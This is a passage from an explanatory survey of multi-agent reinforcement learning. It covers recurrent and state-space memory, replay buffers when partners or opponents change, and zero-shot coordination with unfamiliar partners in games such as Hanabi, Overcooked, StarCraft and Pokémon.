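$$h_{t+1} = (A_{t+1}A_t)\,h_{t-1} + (A_{t+1}b_t + b_{t+1})$$

The processor can combine all neighbouring pairs of steps in parallel, then pairs of pairs, and so on. A sequence of 1,024 steps takes about ten rounds, plus a similar number to recover the hidden states in between.

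In a linear recurrent unit, $A_t$ is the same at every step, so each component of the hidden state fades at a fixed rate, as in the encoder with fading memory. In Mamba, the state-space model in RESeL, $A_t$ depends on the current input, so the model can learn to forget faster after certain observations. A single layer cannot adjust how fast it forgets based on whether an observation contradicts its hidden state, because $A_t$ does not depend on that state. A second layer can, because its input already contains a summary of the past.

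Luo and colleagues timed one training update on sequences of 1,000 steps. It took 66 milliseconds with a GRU, 17 with Mamba and 9.5 with a network without memory. With four layers, the times were 192, 34 and 11 milliseconds. Mamba needed somewhat more GPU memory than the GRU.

This speed makes it practical to replay whole episodes, which removes the need for stored hidden states or burn-in. RESeL also avoids most padding by joining episodes end to end and resetting the hidden state at each boundary.

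At each step, a transformer compares the current input with every earlier one in its window instead of keeping a running summary. A sequence of 1,000 steps takes about 500,000 comparisons. These can run in parallel during training, but during play the transformer has to store information about every step in the window.

| Encoder | Kept during play | Work to train on $n$ steps | Needed to start mid-episode |
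|---|---|---|---|
| GRU or LSTM | A fixed-size state | $n$ updates, one after another | A saved or recomputed state |
| Linear recurrent unit or state-space model | A fixed-size state | Parallel, in a number of rounds proportional to $\log_2 n$ | A saved or recomputed state |
| Transformer | Information about every step in the window | Parallel, about $n^2/2$ comparisons | The earlier steps in the window |

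The Key-to-Door task tests how well these encoders retain information from early in an episode. The agent can touch a key in the first phase, then collects apples, and receives a final reward at a door only if it touched the key. Similarly, an agent modelling a partner may need to remember an early gesture that matters much later. With apple phases of 60 and 120 steps, RESeL and a transformer-based agent both succeeded almost every time. RESeL did better at 250 and 500 steps, although it needed four Mamba layers at 500.

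### Transformer agents for Pokémon battles

In *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*, Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained sequence models to play a competitive game with much hidden information. Each player brings a team of Pokémon and chooses moves at the same time as the opponent. In the four oldest versions of the game, players see the opponent's team only as the battle reveals it. The agent's observation includes only the opponent's active Pokémon, so the agent has to remember the others.

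The training data came from 475,000 battles between people on a public website. Grigsby and colleagues reconstructed what each player had seen, which gave about 950,000 sequences averaging 40 steps. At this length, a transformer can process the whole battle from the first turn, so training needs no saved states.

The transformer's output $h_t$ goes to an actor and a critic. The critic learns action values with ordinary one-step Q-learning targets, and the actor learns partly by imitating the recorded players. In one version, the actor's loss is

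$$L_{\text{actor}} = -\,\mathbb{1}\big[\,Q(h_t,a_t) > \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,Q(h_t,a)\,\big]\;\log \pi(a_t \mid h_t)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so the actor imitates only moves for which the critic's estimated value is above the policy's average. The model is never trained to predict the opponent's team or moves, so the opponent modelling is implicit. However, the training signal includes more than reward, because people had chosen the moves with their own opponents in mind.

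The largest model, with 200 million parameters, had an estimated 41% to 58% chance of beating a randomly chosen human player, depending on the version of the game. After further training on millions of self-play games, the best agent reached 64% to 80%, which placed it in the top 10% of active players. The best human players score between 74% and 90%.

The best agents also played Foul Play, a search program that explicitly infers the opponent's team from usage statistics. They drew with it in two versions of the game and beat it in the two with the longest battles. This shows that implicit modelling can compete with an explicit method, but Foul Play also plans differently.

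The self-play data affected what the agent inferred about its opponents. When the games used realistic teams, the agent improved against itself but not consistently against people, and in recordings it seemed to play as if it were facing an earlier version of itself. Grigsby and colleagues then generated games with unusual teams, so that the agent could tell from the first turns whether a battle resembled the synthetic games or the human ones.

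These results do not establish that transformers are better encoders than recurrent networks, because the recurrent networks had at most 4 million parameters and learned only by imitation, while the transformers had at least 15 million. The win rates also do not separate inferences about the opponent's hidden team from those about how that opponent tends to play. In long battles, especially against rare teams or uncommon strategies, the agents sometimes made nonsensical moves.

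*PokaiTrainer* (2026) applies equilibrium search to VGC, another competitive Pokémon format. Equilibrium search looks for strategies that no player can improve on alone. *PokaiTrainer*'s listed win rates range from 58.1% to 76.3% depending on the team, so a win rate can reflect the choice of team as well as the quality of play.

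## What if the other agents have changed since the data was stored?

A replay buffer records how the other agents behaved when the data was collected. If those agents have kept learning or been replaced since then, the record is accurate but out of date. Recomputing the hidden states with current weights fixes recurrent state staleness but does not solve this problem, because the encoder still processes old moves.

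Old episodes stay as informative as new ones when the training population is fixed, as with He and colleagues' scripted soccer opponents. Stored episodes become outdated when agents train together or when a designer changes the mix of partners during training.

### Which errors a longer history corrects

In the Left/Right game, suppose 90% of opponents used to be type L, but only half are now. The buffer holds equal amounts of old and new data. Opening with Left earned 0.74 on average in the old episodes and earns 0.5 in the new ones, so the network learns a value of 0.62. That value would be correct if 70% of opponents were type L, so the network is in effect using a prior of 70% instead of 50%. The table shows how this wrong prior affects later values.

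| Moves seen | Correct value of Left | Learned value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.620 | 0.120 |
| One Left | 0.680 | 0.742 | 0.062 |
| Two Lefts | 0.765 | 0.784 | 0.020 |
| One Right | 0.320 | 0.421 | 0.101 |
| Two Rights | 0.235 | 0.276 | 0.041 |

The error shrinks because evidence about the current opponent soon outweighs the prior, though more slowly when the evidence contradicts the prior. None of these errors leads to a worse choice of action. But if all the data in the buffer were old, the network would estimate Left's value at 0.615 after one Right and choose Left, although the correct value is 0.32.

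More history does not help if the same opening moves now lead to different later play. Suppose every opponent plays Left for nine rounds, and in round ten the agent earns 1 for matching the opponent's move and 0 otherwise. In the old half of the buffer, opponents played Left again in round ten, but they have since learned to switch to Right. The first nine moves are identical in both halves, so the encoder cannot infer an episode's age from them. The network therefore learns a value of 0.5 for both actions, when the correct values are now 0 for Left and 1 for Right.

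### Keeping only recent data

The simplest remedy is a smaller buffer, which discards old episodes sooner. In the Left/Right example, the opening error is 0.24 times the share of old episodes, so it falls to 0.06 when a quarter of the episodes are old and to zero when the last old one leaves.

A small buffer can also lose all examples of a rare type of partner. If a type appears in 1% of episodes, a buffer of the last 100 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. For a buffer of 1,000 episodes, the chance is about 0.004%.

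Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) report in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that earlier work on deep multi-agent learning had either used short buffers of recent experience or disabled replay. They tested two ways of keeping a large buffer instead.

### Importance weights

An importance weight changes how much a stored example counts in training. If $u$ is the other agent's recorded action, the weighted loss is

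$$w\,(y - Q)^2, \qquad w = \frac{\pi^{\text{now}}(u \mid s)}{\pi^{\text{then}}(u \mid s)}$$

An example counts for more if the behaviour in it has become more common, and for less if it has become rarer. With several other agents, $w$ is the product of their individual ratios.

Suppose a single opponent used to play Left with probability 0.8 and now plays it with probability 0.2. A recorded Left gets a weight of 0.25 and a recorded Right a weight of 4. The weighted average reward for playing Left is then $0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.2$, which is correct for the opponent's current policy.

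The designer has to know both probabilities, which is possible when one laboratory trains all the agents, but not when the others are people or someone else's programs. The weights also don't help when the mix of agents changes but each agent's behaviour stays the same. In the 90% example, each type plays as it did before, so every ratio of action probabilities is 1 and the weights correct nothing. The learner would instead have to weight whole episodes by the ratio of each type's new frequency to its old one, which is 5/9 for type L and 5 for type R.

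Foerster and colleagues add that the ratio is only approximate when agents see different parts of the state. Each agent's policy then depends on its own private history, and the probabilities of those histories have changed as well.

### Fingerprints

Instead of reweighting old data, the learner can label it. The learner's action values would be stationary if it received the other agents' policies as input, but the weights of several neural networks are far too large for that. Foerster and colleagues point out that the network only needs to distinguish the policies that produced the data in the buffer, which form a single path through training.

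A short label, which they call a fingerprint, can mark a position on this path. Theirs adds two numbers to each observation, the training iteration $e$ and the exploration rate $\epsilon$, which is the probability that an agent acts at random:

$$o'_t = (o_t,\ \epsilon,\ e)$$

In the example with nine identical opening moves, the fingerprint lets the network learn that the correct move in round ten is Left for early values of $e$ and Right for late ones. Both numbers in the fingerprint change gradually, so the network can reuse what it learned at one stage of training in the next. One drawback is that once the other agents have stopped changing, the network has to learn that many different fingerprints lead to the same value.

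A fingerprint does not require the other agents' probabilities, but it relies on their behaviour depending on the stage of training. It would therefore not distinguish two kinds of partner that the learner meets during the same period.

### The StarCraft tests

Foerster and colleagues compared these methods on battles in the strategy game StarCraft, with three or five marines on each side. A separate Q-network controlled each marine on the learning team, using only observations of that marine's surroundings. The game's built-in program controlled the enemy and always attacked, so only the behaviour of the learner's teammates went out of date. The exploration rate fell from 1 to 0.02 over the first 1,500 of 2,500 training episodes.

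The networks trained on whole episodes, so none needed a stored hidden state. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of outdated behaviour fairly well. The table shows each method's effect relative to ordinary replay.

| Team size | Network | Importance weights | Fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | No memory | Slight gain | Large gain |
| Three | GRU | No gain | No gain |
| Five | No memory | Slight gain | Large gain |
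| Five | GRU | No gain | Clear gain |

Combining the methods brought no further benefit. Importance weights helped little, partly because the policies became nearly deterministic. Late in training, most actions from the early, random episodes had become very unlikely, so most weights were close to zero and few examples contributed to learning. Foerster and colleagues also had to limit the weights to between 0.01 and 2 to control the variance.

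Ordinary replay outperformed training without replay in every setting, so it helped even when the stored data was outdated. Without replay, the networks trained only on the latest episode. Once exploration became rare, they lost accuracy in situations that no longer came up.

The GRU gained less because it could often infer the stage of training from its teammates' behaviour. If they move at random, the episode is probably from early in training. Foerster and colleagues confirmed this with a linear model that predicted $\epsilon$ from the GRU's hidden state halfway through an episode. The predictions were reasonably accurate even without fingerprints, and more accurate with them. A recurrent context encoder can therefore treat an outdated teammate as another kind of teammate, provided that the teammate's earlier moves reveal its stage of training.

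### Aligned replay

When several agents learn at once, each from its own buffer, they may sample different episodes and learn incompatible policies. Suppose two learners in the coordination game succeeded by both playing A in some stored episodes and both playing B in others. If one trains mostly on the A episodes and the other mostly on the B episodes, one learns to play A and the other B, and they get no reward.

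*Deep Decentralized Multi-task Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Omidshafiei, Pazis and colleagues, 2017) uses this kind of example to argue for aligned replay. The agents store each episode under the same index, then train on the same episodes from the same starting steps. They only need to agree on a random seed before training, so they don't have to communicate while they learn.

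Aligned replay makes the learners' updates consistent with each other, so the learners tend to settle on the same convention, but it does not make the data newer. It does not help an agent whose partner is fixed or learns elsewhere.

The experiments do not show how much alignment contributes. Omidshafiei and colleagues tested recurrent Q-networks on a grid where agents had to capture moving targets at the same moment, but their main comparison was between agents with and without hysteretic learning. A hysteretic learner uses its normal learning rate when an outcome is better than expected and a lower rate, $\beta$ times the normal one, when it is worse. The lower rate keeps failures caused by a teammate's random moves from erasing the value of a good action. With one target on an eight-by-eight grid, hysteretic agents averaged a return of 0.76 and ordinary ones 0.05.

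Hysteretic learning offers some protection against outdated data too, since many failures in an old episode come from teammates that have since improved. But it also overestimates actions whose outcomes are truly random. With $\beta = 0.4$, a reward of 1 that arrives half the time leads to a value of

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5} \approx 0.71$$

instead of 0.5. Omidshafiei and colleagues did find that the predicted returns exceeded the actual ones. Against an opponent that is improving, the optimism points the wrong way, because the old successes are then the part of the data that no longer holds.

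### Learning without a replay buffer

Parallel simulation is another way to avoid old data. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) introduces PQN, a form of Q-learning that runs many copies of the environment at once. PQN plays a short stretch in each copy, trains on the result and discards the data. It has no target network and relies on layer normalisation, which rescales the activations inside each layer, to keep training stable. Gallici and colleagues prove that layer normalisation, combined with a small penalty on large weights, makes the Q-learning updates converge in a sufficiently wide network.

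PQN works backwards through each stretch to compute its targets:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\big[\lambda R_{t+1} + (1-\lambda)\max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a')\big]$$

With $\lambda = 0$, this is the ordinary Q-learning target. Larger values make the target depend more on the rewards that followed. Those rewards reflect how every agent was playing at the time, so these targets suit fresh data better than old data.

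A recurrent version of PQN trains on the stretches of play it has just collected, which avoids using hidden states from much older networks. Gallici and colleagues used it for Smax, a fast simulator of StarCraft-like battles. They ran 128 battles in parallel and made 64 updates on each batch, so the recorded behaviour was never more than 63 updates old. PQN outperformed QMix, a recurrent Q-learning method with a replay buffer, and MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO. In the hardest battles, PQN learned to coordinate in about 10 minutes, while QMix took an hour.

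PQN also beat a replay-based method in Overcooked and averaged 24 out of 25 points in two-player Hanabi. The agents in those two games had no recurrent layers, so only the Smax result concerns recurrent learners.

PQN and QMix differ in several ways, so the Smax result does not isolate the effect of removing the buffer. Gallici and colleagues tested this effect separately in Craftax, an open-ended single-player game, where a version with a buffer of a million steps reached the same final score but took about six times as long to train. However, Craftax has no other learning agents whose behaviour could change after the data was stored, and Gallici and colleagues do not report the same comparison for Smax.

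PQN succeeds without replay, while the networks trained without it in Foerster and colleagues' StarCraft tests did badly, probably because PQN has more fresh data. Those networks had one new episode to learn from at a time. PQN learns from 128 battles at once, which supply much of the variety that a buffer would. This requires a fast simulator, so PQN is poorly suited to learning from people.

### Confusing the opponent with the rules

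A record of past play contains information about both the rules of the game and the other agents' policies. The rules stay the same, so old data about them remains valid. But a learner can separate the two kinds of information only if it knows what the other agents did.

Holeček and Lisý (2026) examine this in *NashDreamer*, which learns a world model, a network that predicts what happens next in a game, and trains policies partly on games the model generates. If the model receives only one player's actions, it learns how the game responds when a particular opponent is playing. It is then learning the averaged transition function that He and colleagues described, which changes whenever the opponent does.

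Holeček and Lisý demonstrated the problem in rock-paper-scissors with some of the payoffs doubled. A model that received both players' actions learned the payoffs perfectly. A model that received only its own player's action learned when the game ended and which moves were legal, but its reward predictions became worse than before training, with an average error of about 1. The reward for playing rock depends on the opponent's move, so the second model could only average over past opponents. If the stored data includes both actions, nine transitions are enough to list all the payoffs, which remain correct even when the opponent changes.

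From this they conclude that a sound world model requires training on both players' actions. A Q-learner needs only the value of its actions against its current opponents, so it doesn't have to learn the rules separately from the opponents' behaviour. Mixing the two does no harm while the opponents stay the same. But when they change, a learner that has never seen their actions can't tell which part of its experience to revise.

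### Replaying games from the first move

Holeček and Lisý train on whole games from the first move. This avoids stale stored states and keeps the early moves that a player uses to infer what its opponent is hiding.

They consider another reason more fundamental, which is that stored positions reflect the opponent's old policy. Suppose a poker opponent used to bluff with half its large bets and now bluffs with a tenth. In stored positions just after a large bet, it still holds a weak hand half the time. A policy trained from these positions will call too often, even if the opponent's current policy makes every later move. Starting each game at the deal and playing it with current policies produces the right proportions.

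Replaying an old game from the first move does not remove this bias, because its moves still come from old policies. Importance weights can correct it, but this requires multiplying the ratios for every move in the sequence. The variance of this product increases with the length of the game and how much the policies have changed since the game entered the buffer.

Suppose an opponent used to play Left more than half the time and now plays it half the time, independently in each round. The effective sample size measures how much useful data is left. It is the number of equally weighted games that would give an equally precise average, and it equals the number of stored games divided by the mean of the squared weights. The table shows the effective sample size for 1,000 stored games.

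| Old probability of Left | 1 round | 10 rounds | 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 960 | 665 | 294 |
| 0.7 | 840 | 175 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 640 | 12 | less than 1 |

Each of Foerster and colleagues' weights covers only one round, so they avoid the growth with game length, but they do not correct how often each position occurs.

Holeček and Lisý compared a policy-learning algorithm called RNaD with and without a replay buffer of 10,000 games. Replay helped throughout training in two small games, Leduc poker and a version of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves. It seemed to hurt in the two largest games, Battleship and a 13-card bidding game called Goofspiel. They scored each policy by how much specially trained opponents could gain against it, so lower is better. The score in Goofspiel was 0.499 with replay and 0.356 without, and in Battleship it was 1.223 with replay and 1.155 without. These differences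 are small compared with the variation between training runs, but RNaD without replay also won 55% to 57% of its Battleship games against the version with replay.

They attribute the result to the variance of the weights. Gradients were larger with replay, and training on Battleship diverged unless they capped the weights. The data was fairly recent. Each update added 64 new games, so if the buffer discards its oldest games first, no game in it was more than about 156 updates old. But Battleship training used 40 replayed games for each new one, so heavy reuse of the same games may also have contributed.

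A world model can replace old games with newly generated ones in which every player follows its current policy. With RNaD, this lowered the Goofspiel score to 0.168 but brought no gain in Battleship by the end of training. In Leduc poker, it made results worse because the model represented the deal inaccurately, until Holeček and Lisý adjusted the training loss. They look for strategies that no opponent can exploit, so their results concern how much replaying old games harms training, not how well an agent adapts to a particular opponent.

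### The learner has changed too

Even if the other agents stay the same, an old episode contains the choices of an earlier version of the learner, and those choices affect the encoder's input. In the prisoner's dilemma example, a learner must defect to find out whether its partner plays tit-for-tat. An early learner that explores at random defects often, so the buffer contains many histories that reveal the partner's strategy. A later learner that mostly cooperates will rarely encounter such histories.

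With a complete history, the learner's old moves do not bias the correct values, because the probability that a partner plays tit-for-tat, given everything both players did, does not depend on the policy that chose those moves. The network may still use capacity fitting histories that no longer occur.

Old data can introduce a bias if the hidden state summarises the history imperfectly. Suppose the hidden state records only that the partner has just cooperated. A quarter of partners always cooperate, and the rest copy the learner's previous move. If the old learner defected half the time, 40% of the partners that produced this hidden state are unconditional cooperators. If the current learner always cooperates, the correct figure is 25%, so the old data makes exploiting the partner look safer than it is.

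Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019) describe this mismatch in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*. Their method, PEARL, prepares an agent to adapt quickly to new tasks, and *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists it as a frequent benchmark. An encoder takes a sample of experience from a task, called the context, and produces a distribution over a vector $z$. The actor and critic receive a sample of $z$ along with the state. The encoder learns from the critic's loss and a penalty that limits how much information $z$ carries. At test time, the agent's current policy collects the context, but a context replayed during training may come from a very different policy.

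PEARL therefore trains its actor and critic on data from the whole buffer but gives its encoder a separate sample of recent data from the same task. Rakelly and colleagues found that drawing contexts from the whole buffer created too large a mismatch, whereas recent contexts worked as well as ones from the current policy. On six robot-control benchmarks, PEARL needed 20 to 100 times less experience than earlier methods, though most of that reduction probably comes from using off-policy data at all.

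A recurrent opponent model cannot use this remedy directly. PEARL's encoder ignores the order of its inputs, and any sample of experience from a task can serve as context for any step from that task. In a recurrent Q-network, the context for a step is the history before it, so an old step comes with an old context. If a learner meets the same partner in many episodes, it could get closer to PEARL's method by labelling its data by partner and giving the encoder a recent episode with that partner before training on an old step. This works only if the partner still behaves as it did when the learner recorded the old step.

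## Does it work with agents not met in training?

A recurrent encoder can only learn distinctions that its training population contained. Suppose that in the Left/Right game, every training partner that favours Left moves quickly and every one that favours Right moves slowly. Speed is visible at once, so the encoder may rely on it and ignore whether the partner plays Left or Right. If the learner then meets a slow partner that plays Left with probability 0.8, it plays Right and earns 0.2 per round instead of 0.8. It had seen both of this partner's traits in training, but never together. If all four combinations of speed and preference had appeared equally often in training, speed would not have predicted preference, and the encoder would have had to use the partner's choices.

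Other partners follow a new kind of strategy that no mixture of familiar traits describes, such as the partner that strictly alternated between Left and Right. The Overcooked agent described earlier, by contrast, met partners with new values of a familiar trait, their cooldowns. Much of the evidence on new kinds of strategy comes from the card game Hanabi, where the strongest value-based agents are recurrent and learn from a replay buffer.

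### Hanabi and its conventions

In Hanabi, two to five players work together to build five stacks of cards, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5. Every correct card earns a point, so a perfect score is 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight hint tokens to tell another player which of their cards have a certain colour or rank. Discarding recovers a token. When a player plays a wrong card, the team loses one of its three lives, and the game ends when all three are gone.

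Hints are scarce, so good players use them to convey more than their literal content. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) describes an agent that usually hints the rank of a playable card. If red 1 and red 2 are on the table and its partner draws red 3, the agent hints "3", and the partner assumes the card is red and plays it. This works only if both players share the convention.

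In self-play, one policy controls every player, so the partner always follows the learner's conventions. A self-play agent can therefore do well even if its memory does not identify its partner. The same was true of Tessera and colleagues' agents that settled on fixed habits.

### Self-play, cross-play and Other-Play

Cross-play pairs agents from independent training runs. If $J(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ is the expected score when the first player uses policy $\pi_1$ and the second uses $\pi_2$, the cross-play score of the two policies is

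$$\mathrm{XP}(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[J(\pi_1,\pi_2) + J(\pi_2,\pi_1)\big]$$

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained twelve recurrent agents with a method called SAD, using three random seeds for each of four network designs. The agents averaged 23.97 points when playing with copies of themselves, but only 2.52 when playing with one another. For example, one agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

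Their remedy, Other-Play, prevents agents from relying on arbitrary choices between equivalent options. Imagine two strangers who each pick one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they pick the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, but separate runs choose different ones, and strangers who pick among the nine at random earn 0.11 on average. The lever that pays 0.9 is the better choice because it is the only one that both strangers can single out. Other-Play finds it by training a policy with randomly relabelled copies of itself:

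$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi,\phi(\pi))\big]$$

Here $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged. In Hanabi, it permutes the colours in one of 120 ways. A code in which blue means "play your first card" then fails in training, because the partner may see blue as green.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
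| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Card prediction is an auxiliary loss that trains the agent to predict whether its own cards are safe to play or discard. This encourages the agent to act on facts about the cards, although the loss involves no prediction about the partner.

Other-Play widens the training population only by adding recoloured versions of one strategy. Agents can still develop a code that treats all colours alike. One agent, for example, used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". A partner that doesn't use this code follows a kind of strategy the agent didn't meet in training.

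Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board game club. They averaged 15.75 points with the best agent trained with both additions and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. The teams lost all three lives in 45% of games with the first agent and 85% with the second, but kept the points they had earned before losing the last life.

### High cross-play without adaptation

Agents can also score well in cross-play because separate training runs have produced nearly the same policy. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) show that an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for staying random during training, can produce this similarity. For policies stored as tables, they prove that following the exact policy gradient with a large enough bonus leads to the same policy from any starting point.

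Forkel and colleagues trained LSTM agents with PPO in two-player Hanabi and raised the weight of the entropy bonus from 0.01 to 0.05. Cross-play scores rose from 15.45 to 24.45, while self-play scores stayed near 24.5. In four-player games, cross-play scores rose from 0.31 to 24.10. Networks without memory needed a much larger bonus to become compatible. Forkel and colleagues suggest that these networks depend on specialised codes because they see only the latest observation. Memory may help an agent play with unfamiliar partners by reducing its need for such codes, even if the agent never identifies its partner.

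Agents trained with Other-Play in the cooperative card game Yokai score about as well with partners trained using different code as with partners that differ only in random seed. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, compared eleven implementations, all using GRUs or LSTMs. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from another. All the agents learned with PPO, so the result may not hold for Q-learning. The partners also came from the same training method, so the experiment did not include any designed to play differently.

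### R3D2

*A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (Sudhakar, Nekoei et al., 2025) tested a recurrent Q-network with partners trained by other methods. The network, R3D2, extends R2D2 and learns by self-play from a replay buffer. It receives the observation and each possible action as text. A small language model encodes both, LSTM layers add the history, and the network multiplies the two resulting vectors component by component before computing the action's value. Because it evaluates each action separately, the same network can play games with two to five players, even though the number of possible hints changes with the number of players.

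In two-player games, R3D2 scored about as well with independently trained copies (cross-play) as in self-play. With three to five players, its scores in both settings stayed above 15, while ordinary recurrent Q-learning and Other-Play scored well in self-play but poorly in cross-play. An R2D2 agent that received text but chose from a fixed list of actions did better in cross-play than the original R2D2 but worse than R3D2, so text input alone does not explain R3D2's cross-play performance.

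R3D2 also cooperated comparatively well with agents trained by ordinary recurrent Q-learning, Other-Play and Off-Belief Learning (described below). These partners used conventions of a kind new to R3D2. A version trained on all team sizes together seemed to do even better with them, and Sudhakar and colleagues suspect that its more varied training helped.

R3D2 probably learned habits that suit many partners, although its paper interprets the results as a sign of flexibility. It trained only with copies of itself, so nothing directly rewarded it for identifying a partner's conventions. Text descriptions of two situations that differ only in colour differ by just a few words, which makes it easier for the network to treat all colours alike. The comparison also rests on only three training runs per method.

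### Partners that play like people

For the most demanding tests, researchers use partners that play like people. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained networks to imitate the play in 101,096 two-player games from a Hanabi website. They then improved the networks through self-play, with a penalty for departing from human play. Other researchers can pair their agents with the resulting bots for 1,000 games on a server, but they can't download the bots and so can't train with them.

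The bots averaged 22.76 points when playing with each other. Off-Belief Learning (OBL), which used no human data, averaged 21.04 with them. An agent trained to play well with a model imitating play from 1,858 human games averaged 19.41, Other-Play 13.91 and PPO self-play 10.16.

The OBL agent is a recurrent Q-network built on R2D2. During training, it interprets past moves as if a fixed reference policy had made them. At the first level, that policy acts at random, so a hint conveys only its literal content and no secret code can develop. Each later level uses the previous level's policy as its reference, which lets some conventions form predictably.

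Playing well with agents from other training runs does not guarantee playing well with people. In three-player games, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that first-level OBL scored 20.52 in self-play and 20.41 in cross-play, while Other-Play scored 23.98 and 17.36. But with a bot that imitated people, OBL led by less than a point, 13.10 to 12.18.

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to the Will-Hanabi bot, a program written by Hanabi players that follows a published set of human conventions and scores 21.05 when paired with itself. The table gives the paper's two-player results.

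| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With human-trained bots | With Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| PPO, high entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| OBL, based on R2D2 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| OBL, based on PPO | 24.35 | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |
| PPO, high entropy, with code guidance | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

High-entropy PPO has the best cross-play score in the table but the worst score with the human-trained bots. The R2D2-based OBL agent does far better with those bots, but it too fails with the Will-Hanabi bot. The human-trained bots learned from games that used conventions from the same family but mixed many styles, which may make the bots more tolerant of unusual play.

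The agent in the last row trained with an extra loss. Chirra and colleagues gave a language model a written description of the conventions and had it write a Hanabi-playing program. They then trained a recurrent network through self-play while also pushing it towards the program's moves:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{self-play}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}$$

The extra loss raised the score with the Will-Hanabi bot from 4.41 to 21.97. A recurrent network can evidently play by the bot's conventions, but it did not learn them through ordinary self-play. The result does not show that the agent can adapt to a new kind of strategy, because the extra loss had already taught it the conventions its partner would use.

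People find unfamiliar partners difficult too. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), experts with more than 500 hours of experience played two-player Hanabi with a varied group of strangers. Two AI agents trained on human data outscored them overall, though the experts did better when paired with other experts.

### Building a diverse population

A designer who wants an agent to identify its partner can train it with many different partners. There are several ways to generate them:

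- Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) collects self-play agents from several runs and adds earlier versions of each, so that the partners differ in skill.
- Maximum Entropy Population-based Training (MEP) rewards the population for varied actions and gives the learner more practice with difficult partners.
- CoMeDi adds partners that score badly with those already in the population, which encourages incompatible conventions.
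- *ConventionPlay* (2026) trains partners that each know only some of the available conventions.
- PopGen, from Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *PopGen*, has a language model describe different styles of play and then write a program for each.

One common measure of diversity is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For $K$ partners in state $s$, it is

$$D(s) = H\Big(\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\pi_k(\cdot\mid s)\Big) - \tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H\big(\pi_k(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

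where $H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Two partners that always act differently score $\ln 2$, or 0.69, and two that behave identically score 0. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) averages this over states and also reports the most similar pair, since a high average can hide near-duplicates.

However, partners can act differently without requiring different responses. Teiletche and colleagues give the example of two cooks who take different routes through a kitchen but both carry only onions, so the learner should do the rest of the work in either case. *JaxAHT* therefore also finds a good response to each partner and tests it with the others. If the score drops, those partners require different responses, and training on reward strongly encourages an encoder to distinguish them.

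### How much diversity is enough?

Teiletche and colleagues measured this in Overcooked. They trained PPO agents with one, two, three, four, six or eight distinct partner programs, repeating programs where necessary so that the population always had eight members. They then tested the agents with scripted partners that were not in the population.

Agents trained with one or two behaviours all scored close to zero with at least one test partner. With three or more, the worst-case score rose sharply, to as much as 39 on average. Adding a fourth behaviour raised the average score by 34%, and adding more raised it only a little further. The test partners differed mainly in which kitchen tasks they preferred, so the experiment mostly tested new versions of familiar traits.

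Adding more partners does not help if they are all alike. In the same study, nearly all the self-play runs used to build the FCP population produced partners that fetched onions. The agent trained with them had little reason to fetch onions itself, and when paired with the test partners, it put none in the pot. More runs may not fix this. If 95% of runs produced onion-fetchers, a population of eight runs would have a 66% chance of containing only onion-fetchers, and a population of 36 would still have a 16% chance.

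Hanabi needs more varied training partners because a hint can mean many different things. Dizdarević and colleagues trained an FCP agent with 144 partners, taken from four stages of each of 36 self-play runs. It averaged only 14.01 with the human-trained bots, about the same as Other-Play. They trained it only once, so the exact score is uncertain, but the bots' human-like strategies were probably different in kind from those in a population made entirely by self-play.

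Hu and colleagues had also tried small populations of recurrent Q-learners. They trained two groups of four agents, each agent with its own replay buffer. Agents averaged about 23.5 points when playing within their own group and about 20 with the other group. However, the groups used colour hints in conflicting ways and did well together only because they rarely gave such hints. Hu and colleagues judged that people would find these agents hard to play with.

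How often each partner appears in training may also matter, but *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) notes that researchers have paid little attention to this. A designer can list most of the useful ways to divide the work in a small kitchen, but nobody has a comparable list of Hanabi conventions. Chirra and colleagues consider it an open question how to build a population that covers the partners an agent is likely to meet.

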